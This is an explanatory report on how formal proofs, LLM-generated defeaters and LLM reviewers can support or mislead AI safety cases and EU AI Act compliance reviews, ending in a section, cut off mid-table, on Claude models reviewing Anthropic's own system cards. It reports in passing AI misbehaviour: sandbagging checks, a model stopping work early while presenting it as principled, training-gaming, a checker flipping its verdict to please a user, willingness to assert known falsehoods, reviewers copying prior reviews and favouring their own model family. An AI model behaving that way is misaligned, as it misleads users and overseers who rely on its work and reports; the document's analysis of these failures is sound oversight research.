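Machine-checked proofs have made formal logic look more useful for safety cases than it is. Lean, the most widely used system for such proofs, checks every step, so mathematicians can trust the result without reading the proof. The statement being proved is already formal. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 such statements, many of them famous open problems. People who know the mathematics review the statements before anyone proves them. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the formal statement it had proved came almost unchanged from this collection, so there was little reason to suspect that OpenAI had written an easier statement to suit its proof.

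Writing a correct formal statement of a problem is hard even in mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test built on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a researcher reviewed every statement that a machine had formalised. When the AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős's problem 728 in January 2026, the problem's published wording was so vague that it was unclear at first whether Aristotle had solved the version Erdős meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

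Mathematicians can discover bad statements by trying to prove them, a method safety engineers lack. *The Faithfulness Gap* uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. If the translator forgets to require that the set contain at least one point, the statement is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Any attempt to prove it will fail, and a good prover may disprove it. Partly for this reason, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on their collection, and they find that the results mostly expose faulty statements.

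AI review doesn't always catch false statements without a person's help. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI that was trying to prove them. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The project recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

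Checking the proof wouldn't expose the false premise in the case for M, "No model helps novices", because the premise contradicts nothing else in the argument. Only facts about actual models can refute it. Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on, and *Formal Conjectures* rejects proofs that use a placeholder for a missing step. A safety case couldn't pass that test, because it assumes every piece of evidence without proof.

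### What a valid proof is worth in a safety case

If a proof is valid, anyone who accepts all its premises, as written in logic, must accept its conclusion to be consistent. In a long safety case, engineers can remove a premise and immediately see which claims no longer follow, so when a new model makes a test result obsolete, they know what to repair. A solver can also show that two premises can't both be true.

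That last check should come first, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. If an engineer had entered as premises both risk ratings from the uncorrected Mythos 5 card, "low" and "very low", and the rule that a risk has only one rating, a solver could have proved both that the model was safe and that it was dangerous. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found a related fault in mathematics. Of 145 translations that Lean accepted but reviewers rejected, it classed 132 as real translation errors. Some of these had conditions that nothing could meet, which makes a statement true whatever its conclusion.

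A proof doesn't guarantee that the premises are true, that they include everything relevant, or that each word keeps the same meaning throughout. In the case for M, the meaning of "significant" changes. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning that chance could easily explain the one they saw. The sub-claim is that M gives "no significant practical help", meaning that any help is too small to matter. The trial's pooled estimate was compatible with models making a novice 2.6 times as likely to succeed, which would matter. If the translator uses the symbol Helps(x) for both meanings, the proof succeeds and doesn't show the change. If the translator uses two symbols, the solver reports a gap, and somebody has to argue that the trial was large enough to detect help that would matter.

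Most arguments in safety cases also make a conclusion likely, not certain. An engineer can write "if a model gives no practical help, it does not make the weapon easier to produce" as a strict rule and get a proof, but the rule is still open to doubt. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that people must judge the evidence, the assumptions and the reasons for each step, and that their judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Searching for defeaters is one way to counter that bias.

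### Asking a model for objections

Engineers may overlook defeaters (reasons an argument could be wrong) in their own safety case because they already believe it. A language model can produce dozens in a minute, and a wrong defeater does less direct harm than a wrong claim. Viger (2025), in the talk *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, so it makes engineers too cautious but not unsafe.

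The experiments behind that talk used two industrial safety cases. One covered an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The other covered the machine protection system that guards CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, against damage from its own beam. GPT-4 read fragments of both cases and wrote defeaters that stated what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. One objection was that the collider case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses, so a fault in that system would leave the machine unprotected.

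Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in a paper of the same name, assessed 171 of these defeaters. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or actual errors in the argument. Viger reported in a talk that about 52% were concrete in all three parts and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases and added about 32% of its defeaters to those cases. The practitioners and the model each found some defeaters that the other had missed. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after making a first attempt themselves.

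The 25% is the most informative of these figures, because it comes from people who knew the systems. It means the developers thought about 43 defeaters were worth having and about 128 were not. If dismissing each one takes fifteen minutes, the 128 would take up most of a working week.

Graydon and Lehman describe another experiment on the collider, in which a group asked a model to find defeaters for 58 statements in the collider argument. People rated each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match with a defeater on a human list. The model completely identified more than half. Graydon and Lehman's objections to reproduction tests apply here too, and a valid defeater missing from the human list would not have counted. They add that many published defeaters are equipment failures, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary hazard analysis ought to find. Nobody has shown how much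 a search for defeaters adds to that analysis, or whether it costs less.

### Experts disagree about which objections are good

Viger and colleagues had reviewers mark each part of a defeater as 0 for missing, 1 for generic or 2 for specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how far two of the reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares the agreement between two people with what chance alone would produce:

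kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of 75, or 56%. Both gave mostly top marks, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 57%. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Across both systems and all three parts, kappa ranged from about −0.02 to 0.44.

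When most marks are the same, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so −0.02 understates how much the reviewers agreed. Even so, they differed on nearly half of the explanations. Other reviewers might have judged a rather different share of the defeaters, not 52%, to be concrete in all parts.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to remove this subjectivity by training classifiers to mark the defeaters. They converted each defeater into numbers with BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had marked the same. They then tested the classifiers on defeaters the reviewers had marked differently, and reported an average F1 score of 0.84.

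The score of 0.84 is much less impressive than it looks. On the "what" and "why" parts, the best overall classifier gave the top mark 169 times out of 184, while the two reviewers gave it 102 and 125 times. Its F1 scores against each reviewer alone were only 0.43 to 0.69, so the 0.84 seems to count a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer's. Both 1 and 2 would then be correct when one reviewer gave 1 and the other 2, and a program that gave every defeater a 2 would do very well. If it were right 92% of the time, its weighted precision would be 0.85 (0.92 × 0.92), its recall 0.92 and its F1 score 0.88. Four of the six classifiers got exactly these figures for the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters.

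The classifier's kappa with each reviewer was between −0.09 and 0.34 on these two parts. Rohlinger and colleagues present this as an improvement on the agreement between the reviewers, but they had chosen the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, so almost any third set of marks would show an improvement. The marks also measure how specific an objection is, not whether it is right. A specific objection may be mistaken, or the case may already answer it elsewhere.

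### The right class but not the objection

Bloomfield tried the search himself on a report from HARDENS, a project that had used formal methods to verify its software. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to extract the claims and then find defeaters. The two lists covered similar core risks, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and wrong assumptions about hardware, but differed in scope. For instance, Gemini's list included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and ChatGPT's included the lack of version control.

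Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, though they found the class it belonged to. In the case for M, for example, a model might generate the objection that "the conditions of the trial may differ from those of a real attack". That is true, and the team could answer it with a general sentence about the trial's realistic design. But the objection that matters is that M might help an attacker find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied. A team that had answered the general objection might think it had dealt with this one too.

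Finding the specific objection often takes knowledge of how the system will be used. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the risk that the agent might secretly work against the company. They challenged the claim that the company could catch the agent and shut it down, citing among other things the delay between detection and response, improvements in the model while the claim was still in force, and code already inside products that customers had bought. The last challenge would probably occur only to someone who had thought about robots leaving the factory.

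Bloomfield also worries about what he calls swamping. Almost anything can be a defeater, and a program could produce hundreds by supposing, for each requirement in a safety standard, that the system fails to meet it. Reviewers who work through these plausible, well-written objections have less time for the few that could invalidate the case. This weakens Viger's argument that false doubt is harmless. A file with 171 objections and 171 answers looks thorough, so a manager may trust the case more even if the key objection is missing.

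Good records can reduce the problem. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater with its context and assumptions, so that later reviewers can follow the reasoning. A team can also sort the objections by how much each would damage the top claim if true, and start with those that would defeat it outright. People have to do this sorting, or at least check it, because it takes the judgement that the models lacked in Bloomfield's trial.

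### Estimating how many objections are still missing

A reviewer with a list of defeaters would like to know how many it is missing. To estimate this, Bloomfield borrowed a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have tags. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

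For defeaters, two models play the part of the two catches. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of their lists, *m* the number of defeaters on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that is also on the first should be about the same as the share of all defeaters that the first model found:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one model lists 30 defeaters and another lists 28, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is *N* = 30 × 28 / 20 = 42. The two lists together contain 30 + 28 − 20 = 38 different defeaters, so about 4 are missing. In his comparison, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 from an overall list of 40, and about 30 from the 20 most important. He called the numbers speculative and not meaningful in themselves.

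The result depends heavily on what counts as the same defeater. In Bloomfield's comparison, one of ChatGPT's defeaters was that too much abstraction in a model of the system could hide real defects, and one of Gemini's was that a particular model left out timing and hardware failures. A reviewer could count these as one defeater or two. If a stricter reviewer counted 15 shared defeaters in the example instead of 20, *N* would rise to 56. The lists would contain 43 different defeaters, and the estimated number missing would rise from 4 to 13.

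The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they tend to find the same well-known objections and miss the same unusual ones. Suppose the case really has 62 defeaters. Of these, 42 appear in textbooks and published safety cases. Neither model would find the other 20, which depend on details of this system. Even if the two models found their 30 and 28 independently from the 42, they would share about 30 × 28 / 42 = 20. The formula would again give 42, with 4 missing instead of the true 24, because it counts only the defeaters that the models are capable of finding. If the models also tend to find the same ones among the 42, they will share more than 20, and the estimate will be even lower.

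A person who knows the system would be a better source for the second list of defeaters than another language model, provided that they write their list before seeing the model's. People and models also share some blind spots, so the estimate of missing defeaters would probably still be too low. It is therefore a good reason to keep looking when it is high, but not a good reason to stop when it is low. Planting known errors in a case gives a more direct measure of what a search misses.

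## Having a model review a document

In a model review, a language model checks a safety document against stated criteria and returns a score with written reasons. A search for defeaters gives engineers a list of objections, but researchers now also ask language models to judge whether the document is good enough. A developer can use a model review to screen its own drafts, and an authority with too few lawyers to read every file promptly could use one to choose which files to read first.

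### What the reviewing model needs

To set up a review, somebody has to supply four things:

1. The document, as text. A GSN diagram usually becomes an indented outline.
2. The criteria. These may be a rubric in ordinary language, a set of formal rules, or the law or standard that the document has to meet.
3. A scale, often 1 to 5. Researchers differ on which end is good, so a 2 can be a compliment or a warning.
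4. An instruction to give reasons, and sometimes to propose a fix. A person can check a reason, but can do very little with a bare 3.

Developers sometimes cut long records into pieces and have the model judge each piece separately, which causes additional errors. In April 2026, Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts, the longest in pieces, and a researcher read the 20 transcripts or pieces it flagged. Anthropic attributed two of the 20 flags to Sonnet 4.6 having seen only part of a transcript. A model reviewing a safety case in pieces could make the same mistake if a claim is on page 10 and the evidence for it is on page 150.

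### Reviewing safety cases by formal rules

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested models as reviewers of safety cases. Two of them were among the researchers behind the Apollo experiment, and the Apollo case was one of those reviewed. They took their criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks |
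|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | Can a reader follow how each piece of evidence supports the top claim? |
| Well-formedness | Are there circular arguments, duplicate labels, or claims with nothing beneath them? |
| Expressive sufficiency | Is the case complete and clear, including the documents it refers to for context? |
| Argument criticism and defeat | Are the premises together convincing, and what defeaters undermine them? |

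Yu and colleagues turned each criterion into a sequence of steps with a fixed notation for the answers. The model first names a problem, then explains it, then suggests a repair. Applied to the case for M, the output might look like this:

- Issue(G2, "M gives novices no significant practical help")
- Description(1, G2, "The trial tested models from summer 2025, not M")
- Suggest(1, G2, "Add test results for M, or narrow the claim")

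The notation here is only a template to fill in. It looks like logic that a solver can check, but nothing verifies that the description is true.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four human-written cases, from fields such as driving and medical devices, and scored them from 1 (perfect) to 5. They worked with a plain description of the criterion, with the formal rules added, or with the rules and a worked example. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated all 960, again with 1 as the best mark, on three measures:

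- Informativeness: does the review explain concretely what is wrong, where and why?
- Coherence: how often does the model make things up, and how much does it matter?
- Usefulness: would the review help the people who wrote the case?

The table gives the averages over all three measures.

| Model | Criterion only | With the rules | With the rules and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
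| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The rules helped every model, but mostly with informativeness. With the rules and an example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1.2 on informativeness and about 2.7 on usefulness, where lower is better. Since the rules require a model to state where a problem is, what it is and how to fix it, a good informativeness score partly reflects following that format.

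The mistakes were often elementary. In a safety case for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, two goals, one about overinfusion and one about underinfusion, had the same label, G3. Only the overinfusion goal lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed goals that the case marked as unfinished, and none found every duplicate label consistently, although GPT-4.1 did so in one review of the pump case. The models also criticised references to outside documents they had not been given, which does not help an engineer who has those documents. Three models sometimes ignored the prescribed notation.

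Because of such errors, Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers by pointing out possible problems but can't yet replace them. A short program would find every duplicate label and every unsupported goal, so there is little reason to use a language model for those checks.

The scores that the models gave to the safety cases are even less useful than their comments. Each model's average score was middling, between 2.5 and 3.75. But Yu and colleagues measured agreement on the individual scores with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15, about what chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa counts a 2 against a 3 as a complete disagreement, and the four published cases may not differ much in quality, so these figures probably exaggerate how much the models disagreed. Still, an engineer could have predicted almost nothing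 about one model's score from another's.

The study has no human reviews for comparison and no list of the errors the cases contained, so it can't show what share of those errors the models found. The person who rated the reviews had also helped develop the method.

### AIReg-Bench: ten models against legal experts

A comparison with human reviewers exists for another kind of document, the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, had legal experts and models score the same 120 excerpts. Hardly any real documentation is public, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much, so GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the excerpts in three steps:

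1. It invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and the dispatch of emergency services.
2. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it described ways in which the system could break the article. The prompt asked for violations that were realistic and subtle. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
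3. It wrote a passage of documentation as the company behind the system might have written it, with the chosen violation present in the facts but never pointed out. For a third of the excerpts it aimed for compliance instead.

Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, then reviewed the excerpts, with three of them scoring each one. They rated the probability that the excerpt showed compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short justification. Marino and colleagues expected this to take about 20 minutes per excerpt and let the reviewers look things up but not use language models. The reviewers also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documentation, giving a median score of 4 out of 5.

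The experts often disagreed. Marino and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.651, which they call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. For one excerpt about credit scoring, one expert gave a 1 and two others gave a 5. Much of the variation came from two people, one much stricter than the rest and one more generous. Alpha would have been 0.786 without them, but Marino and colleagues kept all the scores to avoid discarding data after seeing the results.

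Ten models then did the same task using the article, a description of the system and the excerpt, with no access to outside sources. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores, using weighted kappa.

### What weighted kappa measures

Ordinary kappa, which Rohlinger and colleagues used for defeaters, counts only identical marks as agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is too crude, because a model that gives 4 where the experts gave 5 is much closer than one that gives 1. Quadratically weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

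weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap under random pairing)

Suppose an expert and a model score four files.

| File | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

The squared gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. Pairing every expert score with every model score gives 16 combinations, with an average squared gap of 4.75. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.75/4.75, or about 0.84. Ordinary kappa, which counts only the exact match on file D, would be 0.08. So a model can be too generous on three files out of four and still get a weighted kappa that looks excellent. Weighted kappa mainly reflects whether the files are in roughly the right places on the scale, so anyone who also cares about the direction of the errors has to check it separately.

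| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts' median | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
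| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its 0.863 isn't directly comparable with the experts' 0.651, because the median of three people is steadier than any one person's scores. For a fairer comparison, Marino and colleagues took 60 excerpts, left out one expert at a time, and checked whether each model's scores were closer to the other two experts' scores than the left-out expert's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two each, and the other seven models for none.

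The best model depends on what the reader wants to know. Marino and colleagues also reduced the scores to a yes or no, counting 4 and 5 as compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash then had the highest F1 score, 0.913, although it ranked seventh by weighted kappa.

### Lenient models and the harsh prompt

Leniency is a more dangerous error than strictness in a safety review, because a file with an undeserved 5 may never reach a person. o3 mini was the most lenient model, scoring 65 of the 120 excerpts above the experts' median and only two below it. Five of the ten models tended to be lenient and the other five strict, so language models aren't lenient in general.

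Even o3 mini put the excerpts in much the same order as the experts. Its rank correlation with them, which measures agreement on order and ignores the level of the scores, was 0.798, against 0.856 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An authority that used o3 mini to decide which files to read first would lose fairly little, but it would make many mistakes if it let through every file that o3 mini scored 4.

In the main experiment, Marino and colleagues already asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". They also tried asking GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair".

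| GPT-4o's scores | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the experts' median | +0.458 | +0.125 |
| Average size of the error | 0.558 | 0.642 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| Rank correlation | 0.842 | 0.791 |

The bias nearly disappeared, but everything else got worse. The first two rows show why. Without the harsh prompt, the average error of 0.558 over 120 excerpts adds up to 67 points, and the average difference of +0.458 adds up to a surplus of 55. GPT-4o must therefore have scored some excerpts too high by a total of 61 points and others too low by a total of 6. With the harsh prompt, the same calculation gives 46 points too high and 31 too low. The prompt therefore cut the points too high by a quarter and multiplied the points too low by five. The average difference came out near zero largely because the two kinds of error cancelled out.

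That may still be a good trade-off, because an unfairly low score makes somebody spend an hour reading, whereas an unfairly high one can let a faulty system through. But the harsh prompt also made GPT-4o worse at ranking the files, so it can't simply have moved every score down. If a lenient model ranks files well, it may be better to have experts score a sample and adjust the pass mark to match, for example by sending every file below a 5 to a person. This would not catch faulty files that the model had given a 5.

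### From invented files to real ones

A high score on AIReg-Bench shows that a model can read a short, self-contained description of a system and spot a fault in that system. It is doubtful that this ability carries over to real files, mainly because of the instructions given to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the excerpts. Marino and colleagues told it not to invent violations that came from "errors in the technical documentation", such as lies or missing details. Each excerpt is therefore a reasonably frank account of a system that may be faulty, which a company with something to hide would not write.

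The benchmark thus leaves out most of the failures found in real documents, such as Deloitte's reference to a book that doesn't exist, or a statement that a release is healthy while 77,000 errors accumulate in the logs. The hardest part of reviewing a real file is noticing that the text doesn't match the system, and a model that sees only the text can't do that.

Real files are also longer. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, and the model is told which one, while a complete file has to satisfy all the requirements at once. The compliance specialists Marino and colleagues interviewed described assessments as long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. A model that gives one answer to one excerpt has no chance to obtain a missing test report.

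Models may also be better at recognising faults that another model invented. The researchers had to rework the prompts with the experts because early versions produced violations that were too obvious. The final violations are subtler, but a single model still came up with the ways a company might break the law.

Marino and colleagues compared only the scores that models and experts gave, and left the comparison of their written justifications for future work. A model may therefore have given a hiring system the correct score of 2 for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 mini had information about which fault it was building into each excerpt. That information could be used to turn the benchmark into a seeded-error test, in which a model gets credit only for naming the fault.

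None of the ten models is newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Today's models would probably do better, but this benchmark could hardly measure the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro already agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, and a stronger model that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. There are few firm answers to check against, because no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards that will detail its requirements were unfinished. Marino and colleagues describe the labels as a snapshot from September 2025 and invite companies to contribute anonymised real documentation.

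### Compliance checkers on the market

Several websites offer to check an AI system against the EU AI Act, so companies don't have to build their own reviewer. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of the best-known ones, the most popular of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two use a language model, and one of those mostly follows a script. Eight are questionnaires that apply fixed rules to the user's answers, and the other two analyse test results or documentation without a language model.

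The researchers ran the same six invented systems through each of the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The average report length ranged from 46 words with one tool to more than 1,000 with another. These figures describe questionnaires, so they can't be compared with the results for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they show what many companies get when they look for automated help.

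Most of the 12 tools do little more than sort systems into risk categories. Ten cover the Act's prohibited practices and its definition of high risk, but each of the five articles in AIReg-Bench is covered by only four or five. A developer can therefore learn from most of them that its hiring software is high-risk, but not whether its human oversight is adequate. None of the 12 checks whether the user's answers are complete or consistent.

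One of the two tools with a language model, a customised version of ChatGPT called EU AI Act Insight GPT, gave inconsistent verdicts. Running on GPT-4o, it wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but with GPT-5 and the same prompt it correctly answered "high-risk". In another conversation it called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was right, but Tao and colleagues see the change as an attempt to please the user, and a bad argument might have changed the answer just as easily. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

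A user can exploit that weakness. Tao and colleagues point out that somebody could leave out facts or repeat the conversation until the tool gives a better answer, and Marino and colleagues expect developers to adjust their documentation to suit a model that reviews it. A favorable review is stronger evidence if the developer also discloses how many reviews it ran and what it changed between them. Tao and colleagues advise companies to use the tools as a first orientation, because relying on them could create a false sense of compliance.

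### Favouring its own family

If a model drafts a document and a model from the same company reviews it, the reviewer may go easy on the draft. Anthropic has a practical reason to test for this, since Claude models judge the transcripts in its behavioural audits. The system card for Mythos Preview describes the test. A model read records of an AI agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved. Some records included something unacceptable, such as the agent misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt sometimes named Claude as the agent and sometimes another leading model. Since the records were identical, any difference in the scores had to come from the label.

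| Model that did the scoring | Favour towards records labelled as Claude's, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that it was Claude itself |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An early version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, which could be chance |
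| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 0.1 points, a clear effect |

The last row comes from the September 2026 system card, in which Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. So newer models are not steadily getting fairer, but a bias of a tenth of a point out of ten would change few verdicts. The leniency of o3 mini, at about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, is a much bigger problem.

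The test measures only the effect of a label. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used records from a different model, weaker than any of the scorers, so that none of them could recognise its own work. In an ordinary review nobody tells the model who wrote the document, but it may find the style familiar, or be easily convinced by an argument because it would have argued the same way. AIReg-Bench offers weak evidence against a strong preference among one company's models for each other's writing. An OpenAI model wrote all the excerpts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 mini were among the most generous scorers, but its GPT-5 and o3 were stricter than the experts.

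A second model from the same family can also miss an error without any favouritism, because it probably shares the first model's false beliefs. A result of zero bias on Anthropic's test would not rule this out.

Whoever writes the reviewing model's instructions can also influence the result. In the same September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knows are false, if it considers them harmless. The examples were conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. The finding may not apply to safety cases, where a false verdict could do harm, but anyone who relies on a model's review should still ask to see the full prompt.

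### Whether several reviewers help

A developer might ask several models to review a document in case one misses something. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Marino and colleagues measured agreement among ten models and found that GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from different companies, had a weighted kappa of 0.92 with each other, but only 0.775 and 0.730 with the experts. Both were too generous on 42.5% of the excerpts. Using Grok 3 mini to check GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore usually confirm them and add little safety.

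By contrast, o3 and o3 mini, both from OpenAI, agreed least, at 0.45. One is strict and the other is lenient, so a document that gets a high score from both has passed a harder test than one that gets high scores from two lenient models. Choosing reviewers from different companies is therefore less useful than choosing reviewers whose errors are known to differ. To learn how their errors differ, a developer needs a set of documents that experts have already scored. The developer should also avoid averaging the models' scores, because a 2 and a 5 would become an unremarkable 3.5, hiding a disagreement that a person should look into.

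All of those models worked alone. Agents working as a team could do worse if each leaves the checking to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it. This would be especially harmful in a review, which is mostly checking.

A developer that uses several agents should probably have each one review the document before it sees the others' verdicts. If the agents have to divide a long file between them, the developer can assign one to open every source and another to recalculate every number, and ask each agent to list what it checked so that a person can repeat a few of the checks.

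## When a laboratory's model reviews the laboratory's own safety report

Before publishing a system card, Anthropic gives a Claude model the draft chapter on alignment and asks whether it fairly describes what Anthropic's staff know. It then publishes the answer in a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Claude can read much of the internal discussion behind the document, which outsiders seldom see, whereas the models in AIReg-Bench had only a document's text to judge. But Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decides what to publish.

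### The review of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment chapter for the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026. It also gave the model access to many of the company's channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic, those channels held the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment. Mythos Preview could also start subagents, which are further instances of a model that work on narrower tasks.

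In its prompt, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with the state of internal discussion. It told the model to look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortcomings, and to ignore typos and small mistakes. Anthropic said it wanted to be as open as possible without revealing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it could not stand behind. It asked for a short opinion that it could publish under the same constraints. The card includes that opinion but not the work behind it.

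Mythos Preview called the chapter "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith. It named three gaps:

- Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders did not make its outward behaviour worse. Mythos Preview wanted a clearer acknowledgement that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which roughly means that a model adapts its behaviour to how its trainers will score it.
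- Staff had often discussed a habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. There was reportedly evidence from the model's internal activity that it knew it was taking a short cut. The draft covered the feedback from pilot users and the internal evidence in separate places, without clearly connecting them.
- One claim rested on transcripts from late in training. Mythos Preview recommended confirming that somebody had checked the version Anthropic was actually going to release.

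The last of these is the kind of mismatch between evidence and model version that weakens the case for M, and an outsider would have found it very hard to notice.

Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It did not comment on the other two gaps or say whether it had changed the text. In the published chapter, the key findings still include the sentence "In practice, the trend did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", with no caveat about the missing test. The section on pilot feedback lists early stopping but does not mention the internal evidence. Unless the draft made even stronger claims, Anthropic seems to have left these passages unchanged and relied on the printed review to supply the caveats, which someone who reads only the key findings will not see.

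### Copying the last review

The practice goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7, the release before Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set up the Opus 4.8 review, Claude found information on Slack about its review of the Opus 4.7 chapter, and by default it wrote a very similar review. Anthropic then added a note that asked Claude not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews and listed places where it might find "spoilers".

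A review is no evidence about a draft if it would have been much the same whatever the draft contained. Human reviewers also reuse last year's review, but readers would have had trouble noticing that here. The chapters for successive models cover the same topics in a similar order, so a reused review would still have seemed relevant.

The note is a fairly weak remedy because it depends on the reviewer obeying it. Anthropic could remove the old reviews from what Claude can search, or check the log of what Claude opened. The gaps in the two reviews described here are specific to the model in question, which suggests that the note worked. Giving the reviewer so much internal material also has a drawback. The channels that show what staff were worried about may also show what they thought of the last review, and a model that reads both could learn which kinds of opinion the company is happy to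 publish.

### A second review and the changes to it

Anthropic used the same reviewer and nearly the same prompt for Claude Sonnet 5 in June, three weeks after publishing the card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.

| | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Sonnet 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview |
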